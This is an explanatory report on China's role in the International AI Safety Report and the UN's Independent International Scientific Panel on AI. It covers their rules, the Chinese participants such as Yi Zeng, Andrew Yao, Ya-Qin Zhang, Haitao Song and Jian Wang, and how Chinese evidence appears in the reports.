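# China's role in the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

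## The two assessments and how China came to have seats in them

Two international bodies summarise the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. The older one began with a summit in England in November 2023 and produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The younger is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). Its 40 experts took up their posts in February 2026, and its wider brief includes AI's benefits. Both bodies work mainly from published research, and neither recommends policies. The nearest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the Safety Report's guiding principles.

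Chinese scientists take part in both assessments, which matters because so much AI technology comes from China. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The two governments are also rivals over AI, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Observers disagree about how much the Chinese members can do in the two bodies, and about whether their membership makes anyone in Beijing pay closer attention.

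### The Safety Report

China's seat in the Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, and his delegation urged that developing countries have more say in governing AI, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which more than 25 countries agreed to identify the AI risks they shared and build a scientific understanding of them (RTHK, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit*, 2023).

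On the second day, Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants in the senior ministerial meeting, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. British officials declined to say why. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu's ministry announced that Friday that he had attended the meeting.

On that same second day Britain issued the Safety Report's founding document, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It recorded that the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and promised an Expert Advisory Panel (the advisory panel) of representatives from the countries attending. The statement lists 30 participants,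 including China and counting the European Union as one. China therefore got its seat on the panel by being invited to Bletchley, as every other participant did.

An interim edition followed in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain still supplies much of the secretariat. It agreed with the participating countries to continue until they settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

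The people who handle a draft do so in a fixed order, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out in the latest edition:

1. A team of more than 30 writers, under Bengio, two lead writers and several chapter leads, produces early drafts.
2. Outside specialists in each subject comment on those drafts.
3. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society organisations.
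4. The writers and Bengio consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

The senior advisers are leading researchers who review the draft and are not nominated by governments. Under the original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Bengio, picks both the senior advisers and the writers. Chinese scientists can therefore join the Safety Report in two ways. Beijing nominates one member of the advisory panel (Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on the July 2025 list), and Bengio can appoint anyone he chooses as a writer or senior adviser. His senior advisers for 2026 included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

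The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. A member can tell the writers that they have misread or missed a study, but cannot strike out a paragraph or vote on the text. Under the more detailed 2024 rules, the panel was to meet at least twice while each report was being prepared, and the secretariat was to collate its comments. The chair was to seek consensus among the members and decide the matter himself if he found none. Members who still disagreed with the near-final version could ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

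Britain wrote those rules only for the first report, in its interim and full versions, and planned to review them before any later one. The UK government's overview page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still included the option of recording dissent when it was last updated in July 2025. At most, the published rules have let governments put their dissent on record, and they have never given any government, including China's, a veto over the Safety Report.

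Panel members will also "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice that lists them. The notice does not specify how they should do this or whom they should try to reach. Some members, such as those for Singapore and Switzerland, are serving officials in the governments they are supposed to inform. China's nominee is a professor, as are Brazil's and India's.

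The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. Beijing therefore has not endorsed the findings merely by sending someone to the panel to comment on them.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, created the UN panel on 26 August 2025 when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", meaning as individual experts who do not speak for any government or employer.

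No country is entitled to a seat on the panel. The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied between 25 September and 31 October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly voted to appoint them for a term ending on 11 February 2029.

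The resolution left governments some influence over the choice. Guterres had to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender balance, "with due consideration to nominations from Member States", but the nominations did not bind him. He could not appoint UN employees, or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. China has two members, the maximum: Haitao Song and Jian Wang. Only the United States and Germany also have two.

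Candidates also had to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep doing so. As UN "experts on mission", all 40 members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. The resolution does not oblige the UN to publish what members disclose, and in July Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's first report named its donors but gave no amounts and no individual declarations of interest. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) went further in Byline Times with *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, an article on the panel's links to funders of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. These criticisms concern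 money and industry, not China. But without individual declarations, readers can't judge either a Chinese member's ties to the state or an American member's ties to a technology company.

The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly also wanted the panel's work to inform capacity-building, which means helping countries, mainly developing ones, gain the skills, data and computing power they need to use and assess AI.

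Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may cover military uses of AI, so the panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. This probably makes it easier for members to serve in a personal capacity, since military AI is the subject on which a Chinese or American scientist would find it hardest to speak as a private person.

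The members write the report themselves, with help from three drafting staff who answer to them on its content. They produced the first one in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report rests on what the United Nations text calls "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Oweke says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the states could not agree on detailed rules of procedure and left the panel to devise its own. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish how it settles disagreements and what happens to minority views. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether two determined members could keep a sentence out of the report.

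Governments cannot edit the UN panel's report. At the IPCC, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a milder version for AI, in which an Advisory Council could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political buy-in. Developing countries, for whom Oweke negotiated at the time, wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries resisted any such channel. The resolution contains no approval stage, and the United Nations states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review.

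On paper, China's two members of the UN panel have more influence over its text than China's nominee has over the Safety Report. They are co-authors, though only two of 40, while the nominee comments on what others have written.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, and on 3 March 2026 the UN panel elected him co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The resolution calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The 2026 Safety Report dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, which covers health, education, jobs, human rights and culture.

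### The terms of the dispute

Arguments about China's part in these bodies refer to export controls and the Entity List. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The ones that matter most here are American controls on advanced AI chips, though the US government has used the same power on AI models. Tucker and colleagues describe a directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled items without a licence. It names companies, universities and institutes, so a scientist's employer can be listed even if no rule applies to the scientist.

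Credibility is how far an audience believes that an assessment is scientifically sound. Legitimacy is how far the audience accepts that it came from a fair process and from people entitled to produce it. Oweke thinks the two conflict, because governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities and represent their circumstances, but too much government involvement can make a body lose its scientific credibility. An audience can also find an assessment credible but not legitimate. For example, an official in Beijing might find every page of the Safety Report accurate and still regard it as a British project that China had no part in designing.

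One of two disputed questions about China's role is what limited it. The rules of both bodies restrict all participants. A Chinese nominee who could offer only technical feedback was in the same position as the nominee from Chile, so a small Chinese influence on the text is not in itself evidence that rivalry with the United States limited China's role. Rivalry, and export controls in particular, is an obvious possible explanation, but showing this would require finding something that Chinese scientists could not do and others in the same role could, or a seat that politics kept them from taking up. Beijing's own choices about whom to send and how much to invest in the work could also have kept the role small.

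The other question is whether Chinese officials see either assessment as more credible or legitimate because Chinese scientists took part in it. Membership lists cannot show this. Better evidence would be officials citing the findings or drawing on them in policy, along with some reason to think they would not have done so if all the authors had been foreign.

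## The Chinese scientists in the International AI Safety Report

Four people from institutions in mainland China have worked on the Safety Report, all of them on all three editions. Yi Zeng comments on drafts as the Chinese government's nominee to the advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang review them as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng is one of the writers. The table classifies people by the institution they worked for because the published lists don't include nationalities.

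| | Interim edition, May 2024 | Full edition, January 2025 | Key updates, October and November 2025 | Full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Advisory panel | Advisory panel | Advisory panel | Advisory panel |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
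| Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Writer | Writer | No role | Writer |

Two people from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology also took part in the first two editions. Leila Khalatbari was a writer on both, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser until she took a job at Meta. Neither worked on the key updates or the 2026 edition, and nobody from a Hong Kong institution replaced them. Khalatbari's departure means little by itself, since 15 of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group did not write for the 2026 edition.

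The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) had 75 contributing experts, including six from institutions in China and Hong Kong. The figure was six of 96 in January 2025 and four of more than 100 in 2026. Most countries had fewer. Bengio and colleagues list 24 senior advisers for 2026, two of whom worked at Tsinghua. Only American and British institutions supplied more, with American universities alone supplying seven.

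The key updates are shorter reports that the team issued between the two full editions. There were two, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), and neither had a writer from a Chinese institution, probably because the teams were smaller. The UK government lists 18 writers for the October update and 13 for the November update, while the 2026 edition had 33. One of those 33 was from a Chinese institution, and 14 of the other 32 also worked on neither update.

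### Yi Zeng

Zeng held his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, throughout the work on all three editions. He directs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at its Institute of Automation, according to the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab's *Yi Zeng*. He also founded the institute's research centre on AI ethics and governance.

By April 2025 he had two more posts, both closer to the Safety Report's subject. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems that are far more capable than people in line with human aims. He was still at the academy in February 2026, but by July his main employer was Renmin University in Beijing, where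 he held a chair.

Zeng also advises the Chinese state. He is a board member of the national committee on governing "next generation" AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a member of an AI ethics subcommittee. An older biography, TU Wien's *Yi Zeng*, places the governance committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose vice minister led China's delegation at Bletchley. That connection may have led to his nomination, though the contributor lists do not identify the office that nominated him. He already had long experience of international committees, having served on expert groups at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

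Zeng's documented links to Chinese companies come from joint work. He is one of two leaders of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, which organises China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen. Its contributors include people from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and the state telecoms companies, as well as two state bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Internet Network Information Center. Several of these organisations also appear with him in an earlier report from the same programme, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The reports show that he works with the companies, but not that any of them pays him.

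Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge leads the Wuzhen programme with Zeng and was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Safety Report. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter of that report and also contributed to the Wuzhen report.

#### His views on AI risk

In public, Zeng describes the risks of AI in stronger terms than the Safety Report does. The interim edition listed loss of control over AI as something that could emerge and added that researchers dispute how likely it is. In July 2026, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them to extinction had always existed, because nobody had yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, also reports him saying that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI and that people should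 therefore never let AI make decisions for them.

Zeng gave a fuller account in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published that February, contains extracts in English. Developers now steer their models largely by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Zeng said this would probably fail with a superintelligence. He would rather see a system develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than have rules instilled from outside. This position is unusual, and it rests partly on his view that such a system might be self-aware.

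Zeng's political views in the interview were more conventional. He warned against an arms race and said that someone could perhaps build the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but nobody could make it safe for everyone that way. He wanted an international body with the power to act, and he said the UN panel and the Global Dialogue should go deeper. He said developed countries with advanced technology had a special duty, and he recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to the world. He also said it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right. He said this in the Party's own newspaper while praising government policy, so his warnings do not put him at odds with the authorities who nominated him.

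His own research gives the worry limited support. At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, he said his team had catalogued 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current language models (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*). Zeng concluded that many risks had yet to surface. But models may never show the remaining patterns, and the total of 176 depends on how finely his team divided up the behaviour.

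The Wuzhen report is more measured than Zeng's own statements. The writing group, which includes him, puts crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems first because these already do harm. It describes catastrophic and existential risks as "insufficiently understood" and asks for forward-looking assessment, with dangerous-capability tests before release and a way to shut systems down. The report's tone is fairly close to that of the Safety Report. Both texts come from large groups and carry very similar disclaimers.

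#### What the panel seat let him change

In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the advisory panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. Zeng therefore had a say in what the first edition covered and a chance to correct it. Since October 2025, the contributor pages have described the panel's role as "technical feedback only", a phrase that does not appear in the two earlier editions' lists. The panel's role may have shrunk, or the pages may just describe it more carefully.

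The scope did change afterwards. The first two editions each had a section on the global divide in AI between rich and poor countries, a subject close to the case China made at Bletchley for giving developing countries more say. The 2026 edition lists no such section in its contents. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation". Zeng may have wanted to keep the topic, or he may have had no objection to dropping it.

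His comments on particular passages are harder to trace. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the Safety Report's editions have no such annex, so a reader cannot match any sentence to a comment from Zeng or another nominee. The interim edition included a page headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists one in its contents, so any dissent a nominee recorded in those editions would have to be in a footnote.

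Zeng was only a reviewer of the latest edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, its catalogue entry lists 92 authors, including Zeng and other members of the advisory panel.

### Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang

Bengio chose the two senior advisers himself and had worked with both before the Safety Report existed. In October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). At these meetings, senior scientists from China and elsewhere draft joint statements on AI risk. Yao, Zhang and Russell all later became senior advisers to the Safety Report. Bengio seems to have turned to people he already knew and trusted, although he might well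 have picked scientists of their standing anyway.

Yao is the more eminent as a scientist. He won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on the theory of computation, including some of the foundations of modern cryptography. AI safety is a small part of his institute's work at Tsinghua. Tsinghua IIIS's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, gives it three pages, compared with 13 on large models and 13 on robotics. Much of the rest covers quantum computing and other branches of computer science. Yao brings scientific authority and a general grasp of the field, but others at the institute may well do more safety research than he does.

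Zhang came to Tsinghua from industry. He held senior posts at Microsoft, where he ran the research laboratory in Beijing, and was then president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, until 2019. After leaving Baidu, he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He is the only one of the four to have helped run a large Chinese AI developer, but he left it years before the Safety Report began. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which shows why a scientist's institution is a safer guide than nationality to who counts as Chinese here.

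Their views on AI risk are best documented in statements they signed with others. The dialogues have taken place five times: in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. In London, the participants drafted and signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill and no state backing could have some of a national government's attack methods within a year. They asked countries to treat this as a shared threat and prepare for it together.

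Both men also belong to the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on the Safety Report to set out what researchers should work on next. Yao, Zhang, Lan Xue of Tsinghua, Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI are the five members of the 14-person committee who work at Chinese institutions. Bengio and Russell are also members. The Chinese share is far larger than among the Safety Report's senior advisers. Committee members see the draft in several rounds.

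Yao and Zhang had no more formal power over the Safety Report than the advisory panel. If they had any advantage over Zeng, it was their personal connection to Bengio, who had the last word on the text and had been meeting both of them regularly for as long as the Safety Report had existed. He would presumably have been inclined to take criticism from either of them seriously.

The same closeness limits what an outsider can learn about Chinese opinion from their presence. Bengio picked two scientists who already shared his concern about catastrophic risks and had signed statements with him about those risks. Their presence is evidence that prominent people in Beijing hold such views. Finding out how far Chinese computer scientists in general agree with the Safety Report would require hearing from some who had doubts, and neither the rules nor the lists suggest that anyone sought them out.

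### Kwan Yee Ng and Concordia AI

Ng had the most direct access to the text, as a member of the writing group, which had full discretion over the content under Bengio. Ng is also one of only four people who have been in the group for all three editions, along with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute.

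The lists do not show how much Ng wrote, because they do not assign sections to individual writers. The 2026 team ranked lead writers and chapter leads first, then four "core writers", then a writing group of 24 that included Ng. A member of that last group might have drafted a whole section or a few paragraphs. Ng would be the obvious person to supply material on Chinese companies and rules, since Concordia AI specialises in AI safety in China, but this is a guess based on Ng's employer, and nothing in the lists confirms it.

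Concordia AI, founded by Tse, is a small organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It is not a government body or a developer of AI models. In addition to Ng's contribution to the Safety Report, the organisation commented on the draft, for which the UK government thanked it separately in January 2025. Concordia AI has also written a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute. The World Internet Conference cites both that framework and the 2026 Safety Report in its notes. A fairly small group of people thus connects the Safety Report, the Singapore document and the Chinese reports on the same subject, and Concordia AI's staff are involved in most of them.

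### Chinese evidence in the text

Chinese research can also get into the Safety Report through writers elsewhere, who can read Chinese papers and test Chinese models. Bengio added the best-known Chinese example at the front of the January 2025 edition, in a late note on recent advances. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 the following month. Models had begun to do better on hard problems by using more computing power for each answer, which is expensive, and Bengio cited R1 as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

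The two key updates that preceded the 2026 edition relied heavily on American material to measure performance and describe what companies do. The October update has one chart of scores on a very hard set of exam questions and another on fixing software faults, with data from Scale AI and Epoch AI, both American organisations. The update notes that most tests of AI models are in English only and may therefore overstate how well models perform in other languages, a limitation that applies equally to Chinese.

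The November update covered company practice. The UK government's text cites three Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as examples of stronger protection against biological weapons. It also charts how often "prompt injection" (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards) succeeds. The chart shows five American developers in separate colours and groups the rest under "Other". That group could include a Chinese model, but the chart gives no information about any particular Chinese company. The figures came from the developers' own reports, so the lack of Chinese examples may be due as much to what companies publish as to where the writers looked.

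The gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The November update put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones and warned that developers cannot control how people use them. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. Evidence about how those companies test their models before release would be more useful to a government than another set of results from an American laboratory.

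Some Chinese material on risk management was available. TC260, a national standards committee, issued an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September 2026, too late for the latest edition of the International AI Safety Report. It includes a full English text, a method for grading risks and an appendix on AI agents, and its preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It is a guide for developers, like its predecessors, and offers much less evidence about their actual practices.

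Reviewers from Chinese companies could have supplied some of that. Eighteen companies commented on the draft of the 2026 edition, including LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None was from mainland China or Hong Kong, though Zhipu.ai had reviewed the previous edition. Nine months later, staff from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed to the Wuzhen report.

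## China's two members of the UN panel

China's two members of the UN panel are Jian Wang and Haitao Song. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing business of the e-commerce group Alibaba, whereas no companies in mainland China supplied reviewers for the 2026 Safety Report. Song runs an institute in Shanghai that turns research on AI and robots into products. Their official biographies are about building technology and do not mention catastrophic risk, a subject on which Yi Zeng, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have all spoken out.

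### Haitao Song

Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had studied. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) also lists him as president of the university itself, which is almost certainly a mistranslation. His institute is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI.

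The university took its profile of Song from his own institute, so it is flattering. According to the profile, his team has helped draft more than 100 industrial, national and international standards, and the institute has helped start more than 20 technology companies in six years. Song also leads China's working group on high-performance computing and AI in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots. An industrial AI centre he runs in Shanghai has contributed to proposals for international standards, including safety requirements for humanoid robots. That work is his closest documented link to AI safety, and it is quite different from Zeng's focus on loss-of-control risks.

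The profile also praises Song for "advocating for Chinese perspectives in international AI policy conversations". Panel members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from a government, but they remain free to agree with one. Other members also hold official posts. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

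### Jian Wang

Wang's official biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as the "founder and architect" of Alibaba Cloud. He graduated from Hangzhou University and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In 2017 he set up a foundation for scientific and technological innovation. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in the eastern province of Zhejiang.

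Wang therefore brings the panel first-hand knowledge of how a large Chinese cloud company works. None of the four people from mainland institutions in the Safety Report has as much, though Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, comes closest. The biography does not mention whether Wang still has a financial interest in Alibaba, and the UN is not required to publish what he disclosed.

Ties to industry are common on the panel. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, including researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Their current jobs raise a bigger question about independence than any question raised by Wang's past at Alibaba.

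### Open call or nomination?

The public record does not show whether the Chinese government nominated either man, but both applied. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required anyone seeking one of the unpaid posts to complete an online form and email a CV. The UN confirms that all 40 members were among the more than 2,600 applicants.

People who applied could also have a government's backing, because the Secretary-General had to consider nominations from states as well. Some countries may have screened their candidates first. In Algeria, the University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told researchers to submit their files to their home institution by 20 October for a "national validation step" before they applied to the UN. No published document shows that China had a similar step. Still, it would be surprising if the leader of China's BRICS working group on AI had applied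 without officials knowing and approving.

Chinese accounts of the selection don't make clear who proposed the two men. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article, calls them candidates and does not mention a nomination. *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (Yao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls them "nominees", but it uses the word for all 40 people on the list, so it probably means only that the Secretary-General had put them forward. Song's university celebrated his appointment without mentioning who had proposed him. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* mentions an independent review of the candidates but no government's preferences.

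This silence is weak evidence that Beijing had no part in the nominations, because a government that had nominated someone to an independent panel would have some reason not to publicize it. Beijing's role is clearer in the Safety Report, where Zeng holds a seat reserved for a government nominee.

The General Assembly appointed the whole list on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States requested, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

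### The limit of two per nationality

The states changed their draft rules on nationality and nominations several times in the summer of 2025. Under an earlier draft, China might have had more or fewer than two members.

- The UN General Assembly's second revised draft set no limit on nationality. The Secretary-General was to consider nominations by states and "other nominations" alike.
- The UN General Assembly's third revision kept both kinds of nomination and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality.
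- In the fourth revision, of 17 July, the UN General Assembly text had lost the nationality limit and all mention of nominations. It allowed no more than two members with the same affiliation.
- The final resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August, restored the nationality limit, kept the limit on affiliation and brought back nominations by states. The "other nominations" did not return.

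The drafts don't record who asked for each change. Oweke describes a dispute between developing and richer countries over government influence. The final wording looks like a compromise between the two groups, since nominations counted but did not bind the Secretary-General.

Under the July draft, Guterres could have recommended three or more Chinese scientists, or three or more Americans, as long as no more than two worked for the same institution. The nationality limit therefore restrained both countries, and it may have kept out some very good people, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* warned soon after the resolution passed.

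In practice the limit affected China more, because it is based on nationality rather than workplace. Only two members are listed as American, the same number as for China, but eight hold posts at American universities. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia are both at Princeton, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino co-chair, is also a professor at Columbia. According to the UN's list, only Song and Wang have posts at Chinese institutions. The difference probably has more to do with where scientists choose to build careers than with anything the UN did, but it means that far more of the panel's members know American AI research firsthand than Chinese research.

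### No Chinese scientist in both bodies

Neither Song nor Wang has worked on the Safety Report, but some panel members from other countries have. Bengio leads both the panel and the report, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is a panel member and a listed author of the 2026 report.

The nationality limit partly explains the separation. Once Guterres had chosen Song and Wang, he could not add Zeng or any other Chinese national. The UN has not published the names of unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zeng applied.

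Zeng had a good claim to a seat on the panel. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his research group, lists him as a past member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The Secretary-General convened that temporary body in 2023, and its 2024 final report proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Its other Chinese member was Linghan Zhang, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng and Zhang therefore helped to recommend the panel, but neither now sits on it.

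China has sent different people to three international bodies, and only Zeng has served on more than one. This gives more Chinese experts experience of such work, but neither Song nor Wang can draw on experience of three editions of the Safety Report, as Bengio can when the UN panel covers the same topics. The panel's first report does cite Zeng's index of how well countries govern AI, in a passage on how rarely anyone measures whether governance works.

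### China in the preliminary report

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, presents China mainly as the second AI power, some way behind the United States. According to United Nations figures, the United States has 75% of top AI computing power and China has 15%, leaving 10% for the rest of the world. The figures cover the 500 largest AI supercomputers known to researchers in 2025, so they would miss any that a company or government had kept secret.

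China looks stronger when measured by the number of notable models it produces. American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China had a fifth of America's computing power in these supercomputers but produced more than half as many notable models. This suggests that the computing figures alone understate what Chinese developers can do. It doesn't show that China had nearly caught up, because the count gives a modest model the same weight as a leading one.

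The panel does not discuss American export controls as a reason for the gap. It comes closest in a passage on poorer countries that depend on others for computing power, where it recommends wider access partly to reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". One sentence places TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in "East Asia" without naming Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML in "Europe". UN documents generally avoid treating Taiwan as a separate country, so the wording is more likely UN house style than the work of the Chinese members.

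#### Open-weight models

The panel is most favorable to Chinese companies in a one-page box on open-source AI. It writes that after the American Llama and Gemma models, "a powerful impetus" came from Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. It says open models in general let developers in poorer countries adapt advanced systems for farming and medicine without paying to train their own. Elsewhere it notes that a country using an open model can keep sensitive data at home and that the developer cannot later cut off access.

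The panel also warns that once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them or watch how people use them, and others can strip out the safeguards. A table in the report rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" for open models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

Wang founded the part of Alibaba behind Qwen, which may have influenced the praise. However, the same box also names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sberbank, and each of those companies employs a member of the panel. A history of open models could hardly leave out Qwen or DeepSeek in any case. The report does not identify who wrote the box, so readers cannot check whether any members described their own companies' products.

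#### "Authoritarian capture"

In the executive summary, the panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". This is the most politically awkward sentence for Beijing, though the panel names no country and does not define "authoritarian capture". The panel repeats the warning more briefly in a later section, where its concern is the small number of firms that control computing power and data.

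An American official might read the sentence as a description of China, and an official in Beijing might read it as a warning about American technology companies. The wording fits both readings, though the panel's own figures put most of the concentration in the United States.

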